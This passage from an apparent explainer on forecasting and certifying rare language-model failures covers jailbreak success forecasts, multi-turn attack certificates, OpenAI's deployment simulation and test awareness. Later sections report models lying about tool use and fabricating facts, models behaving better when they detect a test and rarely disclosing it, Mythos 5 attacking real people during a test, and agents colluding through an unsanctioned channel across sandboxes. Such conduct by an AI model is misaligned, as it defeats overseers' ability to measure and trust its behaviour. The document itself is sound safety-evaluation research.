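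SABER can also be too optimistic about safety. Nine of its 12 forecasts were below the true attack success rate, though mostly by less than 3 points. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) suggests this may be because success rates look closer to a log-normal distribution than a beta distribution. Under a log-normal distribution, fewer queries have extremely small success rates, so the exponent a grows with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed.

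Biroli fitted this statistical model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. With the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent is about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. A forecast that kept the exponent at 0.5 would predict that 3.7% of prompts would still not have worked after 10,000 attempts, while Biroli's formula gives 0.4%. The two forecasts of the success rate differ by about 3 points, but a developer who used the first would overestimate the number of resistant prompts ninefold.

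### Forecasting the most dangerous query

SABER predicts what happens when attackers repeat a fixed list of queries. Once a model is deployed, people also send new queries, and a few of those may be far more dangerous than any in the test. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 would be.

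Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, which can show how close a model is to failing even if it never fails in the test. Let q(N) be the elicitation probability that only one query in N reaches. For a deployment of N queries, q(N) is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability. The tester can estimate q(100) from 1,000 queries, but has to extrapolate to estimate q(90,000).

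The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that their data lead to the Gumbel type. They have no proof of this, but they support it by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training and by checking the forecasts.

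They first convert each elicitation probability, r, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r).

The score rises with r and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise be squeezed together near zero. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

For high scores, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−x) is close to x when x is small, S(ψ) is then close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β). Its logarithm is a straight line,

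ln S(ψ) ≈ (μ − ψ)/β.

The same line describes the top scores as long as the distribution of the maximum score approaches a Gumbel distribution, even if the scores as a whole don't follow one.

The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of N queries, the tester sets S(ψ) to 1/N, which gives ψ = μ + β · ln N, and converts this score back into a probability, r = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

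Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000, even though the model looked almost perfectly safe on 1,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries about each. They tested two Claude models and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. In most experiments, the behaviour was giving one particular sentence of harmful information. They could calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities, without sampling any answers.

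The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When a forecast is too low by that much, the worst query looks over a thousand times safer than it is.

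Two other forecasts used the same line. The first predicted how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a chosen level, such as 50%, when too few test queries exceeded that level to measure this directly. With 1,000 test queries, this forecast was off by a factor of about 6 on average, compared with about 11,000 for the simpler method. The second predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer if users sent each query once, which could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

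A smaller experiment came closer to a real attack. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the worst query's success rate were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. A developer would most want a warning when the worst query works less than half the time in testing but more than half the time in use, and the forecasts predicted 75% of these cases.

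Certifying that fewer than 1 query in 90,000 produces the behaviour takes about 270,000 clean trials, but these forecasts used at most 1,000 queries. They need fewer because they assume that the line stays straight beyond the data, whereas the certificate makes no assumption about the tail.

Jones and colleagues also explicitly assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that attackers do not adapt their queries to the model. Both assumptions held by design in the experiments, because the researchers split one pool of generated queries into a test set and a deployment set. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion is untested. Angell and colleagues point out that the study relied on hand-made stand-ins for each query's risk, which their own importance-sampling estimates can replace.

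### When the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the worst-query forecast on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

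The forecast error has several parts. One is chance variation in the top ten scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another arises if the true tail curves away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

The most worrying case is when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. In one experiment, such queries made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and no other forecasting method could do better if those queries carry no information about the dangerous kind.

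Forecast error increases when the test set differs from deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test set only from the mildest kind of prompt, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that when two distributions differ only slightly overall, their worst queries can still differ by an arbitrarily large amount if the deployment is large enough.

Their solution is to train the model until its tail fits the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with little change to the model. But the training needs a large set of prompts like those in use, including the rare dangerous kinds. A developer who doesn't know what those kinds are can't be sure the set includes them.

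### How many answers before an unsafe one

A developer may prefer a forecast for each prompt, for example to decide how many times to let a user regenerate an answer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) predicts a lower bound on the number of answers a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If answers are independent and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe, so 106 would be a valid 90% lower bound.

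Testers often stop before they see an unsafe answer, so they know only that the number of answers needed to get one is larger than the number they sampled. Davidov and colleagues handle this with methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They train a model to predict the number of answers needed from the prompt, then use fresh prompts to measure how often the model's bounds are too high and correct them. The developer decides before sampling how many answers to collect for each prompt, and the correction accounts for that choice.

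The guarantee has the PAC form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to set the bounds, a bound for a random new prompt holds with probability close to a target such as 90%. The probability that the theorem guarantees gets closer to the target as the number of fresh prompts grows. With about 20,000 fresh prompts and δ at 5%, it is 87% at best.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model with 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity dataset, generating about 30 million completions. An automatic toxicity classifier graded the completions. The corrected bounds held close to 90% of the time regardless of the sampling budget, and varied little between runs.

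That 90% is an average over prompts. The bounds could hold for every recipe request and fail for every weapons request, if weapons requests made up less than 10% of the total. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't carry over to subgroups, including the prompts with the highest bounds. A developer therefore can't relax the checks on the prompts that look safest and still rely on the 90% figure for them.

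### Certificates for a stated set of attacks

Other researchers define a distribution of attacks, draw a random sample from it and calculate an ordinary confidence interval. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for whole conversations in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*. Their framework, QRLLM (also known as C3LLM), starts from 68 harmful goals, 28 of them chemical or biological and 40 related to cybercrime. For each goal, they collected 100 related questions and defined several ways to randomly build a conversation from them.

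Each trial is a conversation, which counts as a failure if any reply reveals the harmful information. For each goal and each way of arranging questions, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o grade the replies and calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the median limits over the cybercrime goals for two of the distributions.

| Model | Random questions, with jailbreak text added to some | Questions chosen by a fixed rule that reacts to refusals |
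|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65% to 89% | 57% to 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% to 66% | 39% to 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 32% to 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |

The median lower limit of 72% for DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence of danger, although it doesn't apply to every goal. Fifty conversations can't provide equally strong evidence of safety. On the chemical and biological goals, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1% to 10.6%, which corresponds to one failure in 50. Even with no failures, the upper limit would have been 7%.

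The results also depend on the attack distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4 in cybercrime conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about a fifth with random questions, while the lower bound is about a fifth under the other distribution. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different sets of conversations.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying such distributions. The user describes a graph of related items, such as questions or features of a road scene, and a random procedure for turning parts of it into prompts. The program then draws independent prompts and calculates the interval. Anyone can read the program to see which attacks the certificate covers, then change the distribution and run it again.

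Chaudhary and colleagues used this language to show that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of hostile prompts.

These certificates are valid only for the distributions in the programs. After 50 clean conversations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. An attacker may be up to 20 times as likely as the program to hold any given conversation, and 20 times 5.8% is more than 100%, so the limit rules out nothing for that attacker. A real attacker can easily exceed that factor of 20 by holding a conversation that the program would never generate.

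### Attackers who learn from failure

SABER and the forecast by Jones and colleagues both assume that attempts are i.i.d., so the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that improve from one attempt to the next.

Suppose an i.i.d. attacker and an adaptive attacker both start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failure multiplies the adaptive attacker's chance on the next attempt by 1.1. After ten attempts, their total chances of having succeeded hardly differ, at 1.0% for the i.i.d. attacker and 1.6% for the adaptive one. After 50 attempts, they are 4.9% and 70%. A curve fitted to the first ten attempts would show almost no sign of this later gap.

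Adapting does not always help that much. Wang and colleagues' fixed rule reacts to refusals. Another of their distributions used related questions but ignored refusals, and it gave almost the same results on the cybercrime goals for gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of questions seems to have mattered more there than reacting to refusals. But human attackers and AI agents can learn much more from a reply than whether the model refused.

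A tester can certify a model against an adaptive attacker by counting each campaign as one trial, as long as the attacker's procedure stays fixed. The guarantee of Davidov and colleagues also allows any dependence between attempts on the same prompt, provided that the starting prompts are i.i.d. and the same procedure generates the attempts in calibration and in use. Their experiment on real prompts only sampled repeated completions, so it did not test the guarantee against an adaptive attacker.

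Neither approach covers an attacker who changes the procedure after the test, for example by studying the released model for a month before starting.

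## Measurements on real user traffic

Developers can't test a model on future conversations, so they can use past ones, which they usually have, as a substitute. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well this works, using a method called Deployment Simulation. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, predicted how often it would misbehave, and compared the predictions with its behaviour after release. Their study is the most direct test so far of the assumption that the test distribution, Q, matches the deployment distribution, P.

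### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent traffic and discard everything after it in the conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, which counts as one trial. Automatic graders check the reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

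The graders used for the forecast also check real replies after release. A grader that misses half of all cases of the behaviour halves both the forecast and the observed rate, so a close match between the two doesn't show that either is right.

The data come from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the older models are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The GPT-5.4 results below use these later forecasts.

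The study excludes business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Both the forecasts and the outcomes leave out this traffic, so even a perfect match between them would be no evidence about it. If the excluded traffic made up a tenth of all use and had 20 times the rate of misbehaviour, the overall rate would be nearly three times the measured one.

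### How close the forecasts came

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour with an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones. Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with two others that a developer could make with less effort.

One comparison tests the simulation against a collection of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts for its releases. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content in real traffic rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

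The other forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this forecast overall. The team scored each forecast by how improbable the observed count was under that forecast. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

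| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and these became slightly more common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a better average than the old rates. The test therefore doesn't show that the simulation is worse than using the old rates. Either 20 behaviours were too few or the forecasts were too uneven to show that it is better.

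Williams and colleagues also disclose that they miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts when registering it, as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. They corrected it after seeing the outcomes, and the correction made their own method compare less favourably.

The simulation had a smaller error than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't use the simulation for those behaviours and the old rates for the rest.

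### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, which is 21 times as high.

Sampling error can't explain this. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in some 200,000 simulated replies. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit for three failures in n replies is about 7.8/n, so an evaluator would have certified a rate below 3.9 per 100,000. The observed rate was nine times that limit. If the simulated replies had been drawn at random from the same distribution as the real ones, about 70 would have shown the behaviour, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been less than 1 in 10²⁵.

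The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and here the evaluator sampled from the wrong distribution. To find out what was wrong with the distribution, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own post-release traffic. Comparing these replies with the real ones isolates the effect of the testing environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing them with the original simulation, which used the same model and environment, isolates the effect of using GPT-5.2's older conversations.

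The two errors multiply to give the total. Across all 20 behaviours, the older conversations alone never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of 8 to the 21-fold total. The team suspects that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product, and it has since fixed this.

The proofs about shifted inputs bound how far P and Q differ, but they assume that the model behaves the same way on a given prompt in the test and in use. GPT-5.4 behaved differently on the same prompt because the software around it was different, so an evaluator could not have avoided this error by bounding the difference between P and Q.

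Calculator hacking was the worst of several misses. With about 200,000 simulated replies, two-sided 95% intervals would have contained the observed rate for only about half of the 20 behaviours, instead of the expected 19 or so. Nearly all the missed forecasts were too low, which made the model look safer than it was.

An evaluator could widen every limit by a factor of 21, which would have been enough for all 20 behaviours in this release. But even if those 20 were a random sample of all behaviours, 20 successes would be consistent with up to 14% of behaviours having larger errors.

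### What a sample of this size can detect

Williams and colleagues registered their certificate for GPT-5.4 along with the forecasts. The certificate rules out new kinds of misaligned behaviour at rates of about 0.003% or more. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate appears 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, the minimum their audit was assumed to need.

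*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure of 0.003% for a sample of only 100,000 replies. It uses the ordinary rule of three, which assumes the grader will catch a behaviour even if it appears only once.

Both samples are far too small to reliably detect much rarer failures. OpenAI acknowledges that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. At a billion uses a day, such a failure would occur about 100 times every day.

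Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then reweight the results, as in importance sampling. They add that this would not be enough if a new model can do things that users never asked for in old conversations. For example, a model that gains the ability to control a user's computer may fail in ways that replaying last year's chats would not reveal.

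### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't use private ChatGPT logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the rewritten replies with the rates in real traffic.

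Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, even though the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. For three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

An auditor who finds no case of a behaviour in 100,000 WildChat replies can put an upper limit of 3 per 100,000 on its rate in similar conversations. Allowing for an 11-fold error raises the limit for ChatGPT to 33 per 100,000, but 1 prediction in 20 was off by more than a factor of 11.

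The predictions were much worse for agentic behaviours, which arise when a model uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps. Sheahan and Carroll count six of these, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because six of the eight kinds of misalignment are agentic, yet the average error across all eight was only a factor of 3.6. Short chats from 2023 give a model few chances to lie about a tool.

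Auditors also can't read the model's private reasoning, as OpenAI's graders could. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew it was unsure, the error roughly tripled.

### Replaying the work of agents

Developers have trouble replaying an agent's work, even with recent logs. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other programs, most of which will have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

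Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed another model, the judge, a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

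This is encouraging for common behaviours. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. But a test of average realism can't rule out rare differences. If 1 in 1,000 simulated sessions contained an obvious mistake, the share of wrong guesses would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. Yet a model that misbehaves only after such mistakes, or only without them, could misbehave at a very different rate in simulation than in real sessions.

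### Rates that change from week to week

A certificate assumes that the rate p is fixed. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of the behaviours they studied while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were in use. The typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. The change between models was larger only for the behaviours whose rates changed most.

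The value of p varied even though the model's name stayed the same. Users may have been asking for different things, for example because of the school year or the news. OpenAI also adjusted the product during these periods, including the system prompt, and the data can't separate these causes.

A clean run spread evenly over several weeks still gives a valid limit on the average rate in those weeks, but the rate in any one week can be much higher. If a model misbehaves in 0.5 of every 1,000 replies for nine weeks and in 5 of every 1,000 in the tenth, its average is 0.95 in 1,000. A certificate that the average rate over the ten weeks was below 1 in 1,000 would be true, even though the rate in the last week was five times that threshold.

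The certificate also doesn't cover traffic in week eleven. Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on a long period of past traffic to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal effects. Their later analysis suggests that using only the most recent traffic might have produced better forecasts. But a shorter period contains fewer conversations, so a developer who wants up-to-date evidence may have to accept a less strict threshold.

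### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave full conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how others would oversee or score its work).

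| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real users had written the simulated conversations, so the conversations lacked such clues. The model mentioned alignment tests even less often in the simulation than in real use. A comment on the online announcement by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises tend to make the model suspect a test, and the simulation without imitated tools had fewer of them.

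If a model behaves perfectly whenever it classifies a trial as a test, only the trials it classifies as real use provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. A test run without failures can therefore provide almost no such evidence when the model detects a high proportion of tests.

| Share of trials the model takes for tests | Trials left out of 3,000 | 95% limit on its rate when it suspects nothing |
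|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,850 | 0.11% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | no limit |

A share of 99% is realistic for ordinary tests, since the copy of GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of each kind when the researchers asked it directly. A model working on a task may never check whether it is being tested, so the limits in the table are a worst case.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's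 system card as reporting that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, but the result is also relevant to the publicly available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did. A choice shaped by suspicion could be a refusal the model would have made anyway, or an attack it would otherwise have carried out. To correct a measured rate, an evaluator needs to know the direction and size of the effect, and the 43% provides neither.

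Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described some in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. According to the talk's summary, removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common (Hobbhahn, 2025). Awareness can therefore make test results look too good, but the size of this effect is unknown for any current model in ordinary use. For Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

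A model may also misbehave more in a test than it would in use, if it thinks nobody can get hurt. During a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss such failures as artefacts of the test.

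Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests of two successive Claude models. The newer one, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72%, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A drop in disclosed awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model is less aware of being tested. The news site Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests of OpenAI models, disclosed awareness fell from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

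The figure then rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which voiced much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, another news site, reports that Apollo considered its own tests of limited use as a result. Replaying real conversations avoids the most obvious clues, but the close match between simulated and real traffic was found with GPT-5.2. A more perceptive model might notice, for example, that it didn't write the earlier replies.

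### Test runs that communicate

All the formulas for clean runs multiply the chances of separate trials, which is valid only if the trials don't affect one another. Evaluators of AI agents usually try to ensure this by giving each agent its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. This isolation failed during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned shared channel.

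If 1,200 independent runs are all clean, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below 0.25%. If the agents coordinate completely, either all of them misbehave or none do, so the 1,200 runs amount to a single trial. A model with a 10% chance of misbehaving would then produce 1,200 clean runs 90% of the time, and the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 95%.

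Partial coordination also greatly reduces precision in so large a group. With an intra-cluster correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is about 13, so 1,200 runs estimate a rate about as precisely as 92 independent ones. The runs may also not be identically distributed, since an agent that starts late can use what earlier agents posted.

As with clustered prompts, evaluators can't detect such a link from a clean result, so they have to check the isolation directly, for example by looking for traffic between sandboxes. If they can't guarantee isolation, or if the agents will be able to communicate in real use, they can count the whole group as one trial. Certifying that fewer than 1 group in 1,000 misbehaves would then take about 3,000 clean runs of the whole group, with each run isolated from the others.
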